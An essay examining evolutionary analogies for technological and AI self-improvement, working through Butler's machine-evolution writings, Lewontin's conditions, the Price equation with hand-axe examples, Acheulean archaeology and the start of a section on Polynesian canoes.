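# Evolutionary analogies for AI self-improvement: can selection improve a technology without a designer?

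## The argument that tools and AI can improve without a designer

Evolutionary accounts of technology compare changes in tools to changes in species. People make new tools by copying old ones, the copies differ slightly, and some versions are copied more than others. Over many rounds of copying, a tool can change a great deal even if nobody set out to change it. Writers have applied this comparison to machines since the nineteenth century, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Those who apply it to AI think systems could keep becoming more capable roughly as species adapt, without anyone directing the process. The idea has gained interest with the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next.

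Selection happens when some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. In natural selection, the variants that survive and reproduce best in their environment leave more copies, without anyone choosing them. In artificial selection, people choose which variants to copy, as dog breeders do. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, which may have little to do with how good or useful it is.

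### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Versions of a tool differ.
2. People make new tools by copying existing ones, so a copy tends to resemble its original.
3. Better versions leave more copies.
4. So gains accumulate over many rounds of copying, although nobody plans them.
5. AI systems meet the same conditions: they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the better ones get more use and more successors.
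6. So AI capability may climb with nobody in charge.

Few people would dispute that tools vary and that makers copy them. The main problem is that "better" in premise 3 is ambiguous. If it means that an axe is copied more, the premise is true by definition, and the argument shows only that widely copied traits become common. If it means that the axe cuts better, the premise is a factual claim that can be false, since people might copy an axe because its maker is famous or because it is easy to make. Even if the first three lines are true, the fourth follows only if copying is faithful enough to preserve a gain and some source keeps producing new versions.

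"Nobody plans them" is ambiguous as well. A technology could lack a designer in any of these senses:

- No mind shapes the variants. New versions arise by accident, as copying errors do.
- No one understands why the design works. Makers may change a tool on purpose and notice that the change helps, without knowing the reason.
- No one plans the overall direction or pace. Every maker may design with full understanding while nobody decides where the technology as a whole is going, or how fast.

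A process can have a designer in one sense and lack one in another. Dog breeders who know no genetics do not shape the mutations they work with and cannot explain how a dachshund's legs come to be short, but they do plan the direction of breeding. Smartphone engineers shape every variant and understand most of what they build, yet nobody planned the course of the whole industry. Each sense therefore has to be checked separately for hand-axes, canoes, steam engines, evolving software and competing AI laboratories. The worry about AI is mostly that nobody plans its direction or pace. Even if engineers designed every model, the process would still lack a designer in that sense if competition among their employers set the pace.

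### From Butler to "Machine Evolution"

The argument is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after emigrating to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler traced one line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and another from thirteenth-century clocks to the pocket watch. He suggested that someone should classify machines into genera and species, treating leftover parts that no longer had a use as evidence of ancestry.

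Butler also wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection played among animals and plants. This is artificial selection, in which people keep and copy the machines that serve them. Butler thought it would end with machines supreme and humans living under them much as horses and dogs live under humans, an outcome few people would choose. People choose each step because it is in somebody's interest, but nobody plans the overall result. Butler expected that machines might even acquire the means to reproduce themselves, because people would find that useful. He closes the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

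In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that this letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines, and its chapter *The Book of the Machines* reproduces the treatise that persuaded them. The treatise's fictional writer fears none of the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". The writer reasons that conscious beings have had perhaps twenty million years to develop, while machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand. The writer concludes that people should check this progress while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that are admittedly harmless. Some reviewers took the chapter for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd, which Butler denied.

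K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for popularising nanotechnology, described the idea more mechanically in chapter 2 of *Engines of Creation* (1986). He starts with molecules that multiply in a test tube, where the faster copiers take over without anyone selecting them, and goes on to organisms, technologies and ideas. On this account, engineers use a version of the same process when they produce candidate designs, test them and keep the few that pass. Treating careful engineering as a kind of evolution makes the evolutionary thesis easier to defend but also weaker, because showing that a technology evolved would no longer be evidence that it had no designers.

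*Machine Evolution*, an essay in the magazine Humanist Perspectives, discusses both hand-axes and machines and gives a technological counterpart for each of five biological mechanisms. Inheritance corresponds to carrying over design features, such as a screen and speakers, from one smartphone to the next. Reproduction corresponds to manufacture. Mutation corresponds to a design change, which may fail, as with Clippy, the office assistant that Microsoft introduced and later dropped. Recombination corresponds to joining features of separate machines, as in a smart television. Natural selection is replaced by artificial selection, since users' and makers' preferences determine which features last. The essay predicts a further stage, "technoselection", in which machines take a growing part in shaping their own evolution.

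The essay cites the hand-axe, along with the bone needle and the horseshoe crab, as a design that lasted. People used the hand-axe for over a million years with little modification. They copied it without improving it much, so the example cannot support premise 4 and, if anything, counts against it.

*Machine Evolution* also concedes some large differences from biology. Designers introduce and remove changes deliberately, and they can compare many solutions before anyone builds one. They can also revive an idea that nobody has used for a generation, whereas a gene that disappears from a population is gone unless the same mutation happens again. A reader who commented on an online version of the essay thought differences like these spoiled the analogy. The reader wrote that evolution is slow and blind, tries a great many things that a deliberate designer would reject at once, and sometimes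 gets lucky. Machine-learning researchers instead pursue goals, and a good algorithm spreads among them far faster than a gene spreads through a population. The reader found the comparison a little better for organisations, since unsuccessful companies close and new ones imitate the survivors. The reply on behalf of the essay granted that the comparison was inexact and that machine learning does not advance by dumb luck. It said the essay used the term "artificial selection" for this reason, since the term should lead people to expect a different course of change.

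The reply does not fully answer the reader's objection, which was about where the variants come from. "Artificial selection" describes only who picks among them. A dog breeder picks among puppies without having designed any of them, whereas an engineer also designs the variants.

Variation is blind when new variants arise without regard to whether they will work better, and guided when someone or something makes them in an attempt to improve on the old ones. Blind variation can still lean in one direction. For example, a tired craftsman may tend to make axes too short. Guided variation can fail to produce an improvement.

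Selection can occur even when variation is guided. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that a definition of evolution by natural selection should not require variation to be random, because the process can work on variation that already leans towards what is useful. Selection may then explain less of the result. This seems right, and it partly supports both the essay and its critic, since selection does occur among engineers' designs but the engineers' foresight may still account for most of the improvement. Godfrey-Smith adds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. It matters more for AI, where it depends on whether people decide which systems to copy or nobody does.

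### What the conditions for evolution guarantee

The standard short statement of what evolution requires comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ.
- Differences in fitness: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the respect that matters. (Lewontin's own wording required fitness itself to be heritable. Later versions, including Lewontin's, ask only that the trait be heritable.)

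Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. They are very general. Traits can be inherited through genes or culture. Resources don't have to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, their proportions will still shift if one divides faster. Copying doesn't have to be exact. Godfrey-Smith points out that parents and offspring only need to resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do. Stone tools easily meet this standard, and AI systems appear to as well.

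These conditions guarantee change, though, but not improvement, as some of Lewontin's own examples show. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and mutant strands that copied faster took over. One mutant resisted a substance that interferes with copying. With the substance present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant was therefore fitter only when the substance was present, and even then it was better only at making more of itself.

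In the mould *Neurospora*, selection even favours a defect. When a cell contains both normal mitochondria (the structures that supply it with energy) and a certain abnormal type, the abnormal ones take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. They spread even though they harm the mould. A tool could spread in a similar way if it were easy to copy, or if its popularity discouraged people from trying anything else.

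Meeting all three conditions does not even guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier ones have more offspring on average, and wealth is strongly heritable, scoring 0.74 on a statistical measure of how closely offspring track their parents. Yet the next generation has exactly the same spread of wealth as the last, because offspring also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The conditions do not account for this systematic shift during inheritance.

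### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory late in life, found an equation that includes that shift. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that amounts to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as the length of an axe's cutting edge, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an item leaves divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait, and it gives the change due to unequal copying. It is positive if items with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(w × Δz), gives the change that happens during copying. Here Δz is the difference in the trait between an item and its own copies, and the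 term averages that difference, giving more weight to items with more copies.

Each item counts in the new generation in proportion to its number of copies, so the new average is E(w × (z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(w × z) − E(z) + E(w × Δz). Relative fitness, w, averages 1, so E(z) equals E(w) × E(z). The first two terms are therefore E(w × z) − E(w) × E(z), which is the definition of the covariance between w and z.

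The equation follows from definitions, so it predicts nothing. Critics have likened it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that, and that the equation similarly defines what selection is. In practice, the equation divides a change that has already happened into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

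For example, suppose half of 100 axes have a 10 cm edge and half have a 12 cm edge, so the average is 11 cm. People copy each 10 cm axe once and each 12 cm axe three times. If every copy is perfect, the next generation has 50 axes of 10 cm and 150 of 12 cm, and the average edge is 11.5 cm.

The equation gives the same answer. The average axe leaves two copies, so relative fitness is 0.5 for the short axes and 1.5 for the long ones. The average of w × z is (0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 12) / 2 = 11.5, and subtracting the old average of 11 leaves a selection term of 0.5 cm. Now let the copiers be less than perfect, or more ambitious:

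| What the copiers do | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer long axes, copy them exactly | +0.5 cm | 0 | +0.5 cm |
| Prefer long axes, lose 0.5 cm per copy on average | +0.5 cm | −0.5 cm | 0 |
| Prefer long axes, add 0.2 cm per copy on average | +0.5 cm | +0.2 cm | +0.7 cm |
| Copy all axes equally often, add 0.5 cm per copy on average | 0 | +0.5 cm | +0.5 cm |

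Selection is equally strong in every case where people prefer long axes, but the gain in average edge length ranges from zero to 0.7 cm. The transmission term includes any improvements a designer makes to each copy. An archaeologist who knew only that the average edge had grown by half a centimetre could not tell whether people had preferred long axes and copied them exactly, or had copied every axe equally often and made each copy longer than the original.

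Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues against crediting selection whenever a piece of culture looks well designed. That inference is mostly safe for genes, because DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes and mutation is random with respect to function. The transmission term is therefore usually close to zero, and a steady trend implies selection. But people who copy songs or tools have faulty memories and their own tastes and purposes, and they tend to change what they copy in consistent directions.

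Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. Predictable songs are easier to learn, so a fall in unpredictability looks like good design. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied what they heard accurately on average. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the last, singers with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified what they heard. The average song became simpler along almost the same curve in all three versions, even though selection favored complicated songs in the last one.

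A trend towards better design is therefore weak evidence that selection produced it. The equation's transmission term also does not show whether a designer was involved, because it includes both unintended changes, such as Nettle's forgetful singers making songs easier to learn, and deliberate ones, such as a maker lengthening an axe. Distinguishing guided variation from a mindless bias requires evidence about what the copiers were doing.

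The selection term can be large even when an improvement came from very clever design. Suppose all 100 axes have an 11 cm edge and people copy each one once, but one inventive maker produces a copy with a 15 cm edge. The average rises by 0.04 cm, all of it in the transmission term. In the next round everybody copies the new axe exactly. The average rises by another 3.96 cm, and the equation assigns all of that to selection, although the new axe existed only because somebody designed it. The equation counts a designer's work only when the new version is made, and treats its later spread like that of any other variant. One therefore has to ask separately where the new versions came from.

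*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies the same equation to AI and calls the second part a mutation term. Harris stresses that the changes an AI system makes when it designs a successor would be strongly directed, whereas DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people. Such warnings are mainly about the selection term, but an AI system that redesigns its successors would also act through the mutation term.

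### When gains accumulate

Premise 4 requires a ratchet, a process that keeps gains and builds on them over more than one generation, so that performance rises and seldom falls back. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" when the gains are skills and tools that people have improved over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone.

Selection alone cannot improve a tool beyond the best version that already exists. If people keep copying the 12 cm axes three times as often as the 10 cm ones, and every copy is exact, the average edge goes from 11 cm to 11.5, then 11.8, then about 11.93. The gains shrink because the short axes are disappearing, and the average never passes 12 cm because nobody has made a longer axe. Harris derives the general result, a form of what biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. Without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest of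 the original types remain and then stops, so any further progress depends on new variants.

Those variants can be blind or guided, which affects how fast the technology improves more than whether it can improve. Blind variation produces mostly failures, so it needs many copies and a reliable way of discarding the bad ones. Guided variation needs fewer attempts if the makers' ideas about what will help are better than chance. In both cases, copying has to be accurate enough to preserve gains. In the axe example, an average loss of half a centimetre per copy was enough to cancel the effect of a strong preference for long edges.

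Selection must also favour the trait that people care about. If buyers choose axes for their looks, the axes may become more handsome without necessarily cutting better. AI developers can copy their work more accurately than stone-workers could, because they can duplicate a trained model exactly, and they can return to an old version if a new one disappoints. It is less clear where improvements in AI come from and whether the traits that spread are the ones people want.

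## Hand-axes: more than a million years of copying with little improvement

The stone hand-axe should be a good test of whether variation, copying and selection are enough to improve a tool steadily. Early humans made hand-axes in huge numbers for well over a million years, and most archaeologists assume that each maker learned by copying others, so steady improvement should be easy to see if it happened.

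### The tool and its makers

A hand-axe is a stone tool, often more than 10 cm long, flaked on both faces so that they meet in a sharp edge. Its outline can be pointed, oval or nearly round. Archaeologists call the tradition of making them Acheulean, after Saint-Acheul in France, where they first identified such tools. They have recovered several hundred thousand from Africa, Europe and much of Asia, according to *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016).

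The oldest hand-axes come from East Africa. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates them to about 1.75 million years ago, while *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* (Parfitt and Bello, 2026) gives about 1.95 million. Estimates of when people stopped making them range from 300,000 to 100,000 years ago. Even by the shortest estimate, the tradition lasted more than 1.4 million years. *Homo erectus* made hand-axes for most of that time, followed by *Homo heidelbergensis* and early Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* may have made some of the last ones.

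Hand-axe makers in Africa often struck a large flake from a giant core and then shaped the flake. *Continuity and change in lithic techno-economy of the early Acheulian* notes that the archaeologist Glynn Isaac considered this method a hallmark of the Acheulean.

Making a hand-axe could take many steps. At Boxgrove in southern England, about 480,000 years ago, toolmakers collected hammerstones at the foot of a cliff, tested nodules of flint and knocked them into a rough shape. They then switched to softer hammers of bone and antler, which gave them more control as they thinned the axe and straightened its edges. They often finished by striking a flake off the tip, which left a straight and exceptionally sharp edge. Wear on the axes suggests that people used them for butchery. Parfitt and Bello describe an 11 cm piece of elephant bone, with tiny chips of flint still stuck in it, that someone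 had flaked to a convenient size and carried about to resharpen blunted tools.

These makers worked towards a result and chose their hammers to suit each stage. They therefore guided much of the variation among their axes, if only towards a familiar form, and the rest came from slips, misjudgements and flaws in the stone. If hand-axes improved little, the cause was not a lack of thought by their makers.

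### Did hand-axes get better?

*High handaxe symmetry at the beginning of the European Acheulian* (Iovita, Tuvi-Arad and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea that hand-axes became steadily more symmetrical and better made to the nineteenth-century archaeologist Gabriel de Mortillet. The usual explanation is that the makers became cleverer. Sceptics either deny the trend or attribute it to the stone available, the job the tool had to do, how much someone had resharpened it before throwing it away, or accumulated copying errors.

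Parfitt and Bello defend a version of the old view that most of the change came at once. They divide the Acheulean into two periods of relative stability, separated by a "step change" in Africa around the boundary between the Early and Middle Pleistocene, a little under 800,000 years ago. Early axes are thick and not very symmetrical, with a few deep flake scars, while late ones are thin and symmetrical even when viewed edge-on. Southern England has a similar contrast. Crude axes with zigzag edges, struck with hard hammers, date partly from 663,000 to 621,000 years ago, and fine ovals finished with soft hammers date from 524,000 to 478,000 years ago.

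A step like this would be a real improvement, but the evolutionary argument describes a different process, in which small gains add up over many rounds of copying. Parfitt and Bello suggest that different groups of early humans, with different abilities, may have made the two kinds of axe, and that the change may have coincided with the emergence of new species. If so, the axes improved because selection among early humans had produced better axe-makers.

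Evidence from la Noira, in central France, makes steady improvement harder to believe. Iovita and colleagues traced the outline of each axe as 60 points and calculated how far the points would have to move to make the outline perfectly symmetrical. They compared 33 complete axes from a la Noira layer about 700,000 years old with 49 from a layer there about 500,000 years old and 376 from Boxgrove. The oldest axes were the least symmetrical on average, but the differences were very small, and several of the oldest were in the most symmetrical quarter. In the younger la Noira layer, axes made of flint and axes made of a local stone called millstone did not differ significantly in symmetry.

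So 200,000 years of copying produced hardly any extra symmetry. But older axes from two sites in Israel look considerably less symmetrical, and Iovita and colleagues think average symmetry probably did rise over the whole period, beginning before the tool reached Europe. The older samples are too small for a proper statistical comparison, but they fit an early improvement followed by a long plateau at least as well as they fit a steady rise.

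A larger survey also found little sign of a general trend. *When is a handaxe a planned-axe?* (Clark, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) measured 1,097 hand-axes from 45 assemblages in eastern Africa, the Levant and Europe. Outline shape showed no clear trend in any region. African axes became thinner relative to their width, and perhaps more symmetrical, but those from Europe and the Levant did not. At Nadaouiyeh in Syria, symmetry declined over a long sequence of layers. But the European and Levantine axes all date from the Middle Pleistocene, so only the African sample could show a change at the start of that period.

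Some axes from well before the supposed step were already refined. Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, studied 64 axes from three assemblages at two Ethiopian sites only 3.5 km apart. The axes in one assemblage averaged at least 43 flake scars each, and those in another only 16. The makers of the first assemblage mostly used soft hammers, which archaeologists usually report from sites less than a million years old. This is hard to reconcile with Parfitt and Bello's view that Early Acheulean toolmakers lacked the ability or the knowledge to use soft hammers.

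Méndez-Quintas and colleagues conclude that hand-axes did not become steadily more standardised, and that the purpose of a site and the stone available nearby did more to determine what people made. The 64 axes all come from one district and predate the proposed step, so they cannot rule it out, but they do show that crude axes are not always early or refined ones always late.

It is also hard to read any of these trends as improvement, because a more symmetrical axe may not be a better one. Clark and colleagues cite experiments in which varying a hand-axe's shape within the known range made no difference to how efficiently people could cut. If so, shapes could have spread for reasons unrelated to cutting. Thinness and a sharper tip are more likely to be real improvements. Parfitt and Bello speculate that axes like those from Boxgrove cut more efficiently and were easier to carry. But archaeologists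 can measure an old tool's form much more easily than how well it worked for its users.

On the most generous reading, hand-axes improved substantially once in about a million and a half years, and gradually became somewhat thinner in Africa.

### Errors that should have added up

This much stability is odd, because nobody can copy an object's size exactly by eye. People generally cannot see a difference in length between two lines if it is less than about 3%. A maker copying an axe will therefore get its size slightly wrong without noticing, and the next maker will copy the mistake. The archaeologists Jelmer Eerkens and Carl Lipo modeled this process with copying error as the only source of change.

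Suppose that the first axe has size s₀ and that each act of copying multiplies the size by a random factor. The factor is 1 on average and has a standard deviation of σ. After t copies:

average size = s₀

variance = s₀² × [(1 + σ²)^t − 1]

The average stays the same because the errors are independent and as likely to enlarge the axe as to shrink it. The variance grows because the average square of each factor is 1 + σ², slightly more than 1, and t of these are multiplied together. If σ is 3.4%, lineages that began with the same axe will differ by a standard deviation of about 11% of its size after ten copies, and about 35% after a hundred. In most lineages the axes eventually shrink, but in a few they grow large enough to keep the average the same.

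Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, tested this on 200 people, recruited mainly in a university library and divided into 20 chains of ten. Each participant resized a hand-axe image on an iPad until it seemed to match the one the previous person had produced. Every chain began with an image 10 cm tall. The adjustable image started too large (14.4 cm) in half of the chains and too small (4.8 cm) in the rest.

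The errors had a standard deviation of 3.43%, close to the 3% that Eerkens and Lipo had assumed, and the chains drifted apart about as fast as the model predicts. But when the adjustable image started too large, participants tended to stop shrinking it too soon, so the average size grew along the chain more than expected. Only 1% of simulations without this bias produced a final average that far from the prediction. When the image started too small, the axes seemed to shrink, but chance could explain the change.

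A toolmaker can only remove material, so making a stone tool is more like shrinking an image than enlarging one. Kempe and colleagues suggest that stone tools might therefore gradually get larger even when everyone is trying to copy faithfully, although they acknowledge that the effect could be an artefact of using an iPad. If the effect is real, it is a consistent change introduced by copying, without selection or a designer, and is part of the Price equation's transmission term.

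They then compared the model with 2,601 real hand-axes from 21 sites in Morocco, South Africa, Tanzania, Israel and the United Kingdom, between 1.5 million and 300,000 years old. The standard deviation was 30% of the average for length and 23% for breadth. With the error rate from the experiment, simulated axes became more varied than this in fewer than 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. The real axes span some 1.2 million years, or 60,000 generations of 20 years. Copying error would have had to be about 0.17%, a twentieth of the participants' error rate, to produce so little variation in that time.

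The model leaves a lot out. It treats every lineage as separate, whereas real toolmakers met, moved and copied each other's neighbours. Size may also have drifted in particular places even if it did not drift overall. On the other hand, the experiment measured only errors of perception, and anyone working in flint makes errors of workmanship as well. A mismatch of this size is hard to put down to the simplifications. Kempe and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

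- Selection for function. People may have had ideas about how large an axe should be because very large and very small ones did not work well, for example because they did not fit the hand.
- A kind of drift that limits variation. If learners copied the average of several axes, for instance, many of the individual errors would cancel out.
- No copying of size. Makers may have learned from others how to work the stone but found out for themselves, by using the tools, what size suited them. The best size would then differ a little from person to person, as it does with shoes.

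Selection for function seems the most straightforward of these, and it need not have been strong. Given the spread of lengths in the real collection, an error of 3.43% adds only about 1.4% to the variance each generation. A mild tendency to abandon awkward sizes would have been enough to cancel that, keeping the tool usable without improving it.

If nobody copied size, one of the conditions for evolution by selection is missing. Axes would have stayed similar in size because hands did. Kempe and colleagues think novices probably got some idea of a suitable size from watching others, so both copying and hand size may have played a part.

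### Copying or instinct?

Corbey and colleagues question whether making hand-axes was a purely cultural skill. They propose that genes partly controlled it, as genes partly control how birds build nests. In their view, *Homo erectus* inherited a disposition to work stone in certain ways, rather than a mental picture of an axe. Examples include flaking both faces, starting from the tip and keeping the sides even. The rest came from practice, an understanding of the material and perhaps some social learning.

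Birds show that inherited routines can produce complicated objects. Long-tailed tits build round nests out of thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web, using a small set of inborn actions and some individual learning. Hand-reared New Caledonian crows make tools out of leaves without ever seeing another crow do it, although their toolmaking never becomes as sophisticated as that of wild crows raised around others.

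The main argument for genetic transmission of hand-axes is that they changed so little. Traditions learned within small, isolated groups ought to diverge quite quickly, and for this reason the cultural evolution theorists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd had already suggested that hand-axes might reflect genetic transmission. Corbey and colleagues argue that an unchanging function would not explain the stability, because copying errors of 3–5% would have produced a great deal of variation over so long a period, however closely the form was tied to the function. They cite the iPad study in support.

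This argument seems wrong, at least for size. Errors accumulate only if people keep copying the axes that contain them, and weak selection is enough to prevent that. The argument would be stronger for features that don't affect how an axe works.

They have several other arguments:

- Theoretical models imply that social learning is worth its costs only if it helps behaviour to keep up with a changing environment. Hand-axe makers lived through large changes in climate and spread into new habitats, yet the axes changed little.
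- Tools changed much faster after hand-axes disappeared. This would make sense if learning took over from genes at around that time.
- Archaeologists have found hand-axes in China, about 1,500 km beyond what they once took to be the edge of the tool's range. Corbey and colleagues suggest that people there carried the relevant genes all along, and that the behaviour appeared only when suitable stone became available.

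None of these arguments is very strong. A general-purpose cutting tool may not need to change when the climate does. Clark and colleagues think that people used and resharpened hand-axes in different ways at different sites, and that this flexibility may help explain why the tool lasted. The later acceleration has several possible causes, including better teaching and more contact between groups. Unused genes tend to decay through mutation over thousands of generations, so independent invention looks at least as plausible in China.

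As Corbey and colleagues complain, the case for social learning used to rest largely on assumption. The archaeologist Steven Mithen argued that nobody could learn the skills without imitation, and Stephen Shennan and James Steele thought that active teaching had probably helped as well. Clark and colleagues have since added some evidence. They found that average shape differed between Africa, the Levant and Europe, and that neither the type of stone, the kind of piece the maker started with, nor resharpening could explain the differences. They infer that different populations had different norms for making hand-axes. But the differences are modest. A statistical test using shape alone assigned 47% of the axes to the right region, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Neighbouring populations also share genes as well as customs, so we would expect regional differences under either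 theory.

Evidence from living people points more clearly towards learning. Key reviews studies in which modern volunteers needed long practice to make Acheulean tools, and in which active teaching, especially with words, helped people pass on toolmaking skills. Key suggests that effective social transmission may even have kept early stone tools stable. Good teaching could preserve a technique, but it could not remove an error that neither teacher nor pupil can see, so it would have to include some rule, such as making the axe fit the hand. Evidence from modern volunteers may also be misleading, because Corbey and colleagues suppose that the genetic influence faded after the Acheulean.

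The two views overlap more than they seem to. Key describes a loop in which a learned skill affects which bodies and brains do well, and the changed bodies and brains then affect the skill. For example, a *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that steadies the middle of the hand under heavy loads. Using large tools may have favoured people with this feature, or the feature may have come first and made large tools practical. The Acheulean lasted so long that the people copying hand-axes changed along with the hand-axes.

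The design of hand-axes may be partly genetically inherited, but the evidence doesn't seem to require this. According to *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025), most researchers still regard stone tools of this period and later as socially maintained traditions. If the genetic proposal turned out to be right, the standard example of an evolving technology would be largely an example of biological evolution. A hand-axe would be comparable to a bird's nest, and we could learn little from its history about technologies that people learn from one another.

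### When gains began to accumulate

If people did learn to make hand-axes from each other, they may have built so little on what they learned because they were not yet capable of cumulative culture. According to Key, the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault date human dependence on cumulative culture to about 600,000 years ago. By their dating, people had been making hand-axes for more than a million years before they could accumulate skills in the way assumed in the evolutionary argument. The finest axes, such as those from Boxgrove, were made after that date.

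Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, reach a similar date by a different method. They assessed what kind of learning or teaching each of 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic (the period from the first stone tools to the end of the last ice age) would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They conclude that people could explain things to each other openly, perhaps with both gestures and speech, by at least 600,000 years ago. They see the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago as a tipping point for the emergence of modern language. They acknowledge that these conclusions may be biased because they depend on modern judgements about how hard an ancient skill is to learn.

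People gained new skills during the Acheulean, even while hand-axes, one of their main tools, stayed much the same. Key's examples include systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago, and wooden spears and digging sticks by at least 400,000 years ago. The archaeologist Ceri Shipton, whose work Colagè and d'Errico discuss, argues that some traditions in this period accumulated improvements while others stood still or went in cycles.

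Forgetting does not seem to have been the main obstacle to improvement. Key and colleagues examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simpler flakes and cores that came before hand-axes, to see whether people had ever lost the skill of making them. The record has four noticeable gaps of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years, but none is unusually long given the spacing between the other dates. Together with earlier studies, this suggests that toolmaking continued in Africa without a break from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The result does not rule out that people repeatedly lost the skill and reinvented it. But if they kept it, they did so for well over a million years while adding very little to it.

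Almost all researchers agree that a ratchet needs faithful copying, but they disagree about what else it needs. Teaching makes copying more faithful. Colagè and d'Errico distinguish five forms of it: tolerating a novice who gets in the way, giving the novice chances to practise, drawing attention to the right thing, commenting on the results and explaining directly. All but the first work much better with language. A beginner can learn a good deal about flaking by watching, but explanation probably matters more when a skill has many steps and the reason for an early step only becomes clear later. For example, a toolmaker may prepare an edge so that a soft hammer will then remove a long, thin flake.

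Copying can also be too faithful. If nobody experiments, a population may keep using a method that is no longer the best. A ratchet needs some people to try new things and others to copy the ones that work, because without copying each generation wastes effort on problems that the last one solved. Hand-axe makers may have copied well enough to keep the tool in use but produced few changes worth copying.

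Population size is the most disputed condition. In theory, a larger group is more likely to include a learner who equals or surpasses the best of the previous generation, so skills are less likely to decline. Corbey and colleagues object that the best-known model of this effect works only under implausible conditions. They also point to several studies of recent hunter-gatherers that found no link between population size and tool complexity. They put more weight on whom people could learn from. Modern hunter-gatherers often live with many non-relatives and visit other groups, so a learner sees more ways of doing things. A thousand people in one network may well accumulate more improvements than a thousand people split into forty groups that never meet.

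### How selection can hold a tool still

Even with good teaching and plenty of contact, the hand-axe might not have changed much. Once an axe fitted the hand and cut well, most small changes would have made it no better or slightly worse. People would still have made new variants and copied some more than others, but this selection would have kept the average axe the same.

That explanation is incomplete if late axes were better than early ones, because early makers then had not yet found the best available form. But toolmakers could not get from a thick axe to a thin one just by making each axe slightly thinner. They had to use different hammers and prepare the edge before each blow, and a person who tried only one of these changes might have broken the axe. Someone had to combine several changes before there was a better axe for others to copy.

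The methods that eventually replaced the hand-axe were a bigger change. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in Africa were shaping a stone core so carefully that a single blow would detach a flake of the shape they wanted. More copying of hand-axes would not by itself have produced this method, and more accurate copying would only have preserved the old design more reliably.

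## Canoes and a laboratory wheel: improvement without understanding

Hand-axes stayed much the same for so long that we can learn little from them about how a tool gets better. Polynesian canoes are a more promising case, because they carried people across huge stretches of open ocean even though their builders had no theory of hydrodynamics. Researchers have tested whether such tools can improve without anyone understanding how they work. In the best-known studies, they compared canoes from different islands and asked students to speed up a wheel in a laboratory.

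### What the sea selects

The French philosopher Alain (Émile-Auguste Chartier) applied Darwin's reasoning to boats in 1908. He argued that every boat is copied from another, and that a very bad one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. He concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". This would be natural selection, and the builder of a good hull need not know why it is good, or even that it is. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) use Polynesian voyages as an example of such blind selection. They find it plausible that crews with better boats or better navigation survived more often and passed on what they knew.

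In 2008 the biologists Rogers and Ehrlich looked for traces of such selection in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*. They had chosen to study canoes before they came across Alain's remark. Their data came from *Canoes of Oceania*, a 1930s survey based on explorers' accounts and museum pieces. For ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji, they recorded which of 134 design traits the canoes had. They classed 96 traits as functional, such as the shape of the outrigger's booms and the way builders lashed them, because these features might affect whether a crew came back. They classed the other 38 as symbolic, such as painted paddles, inlaid shell and carved figureheads.

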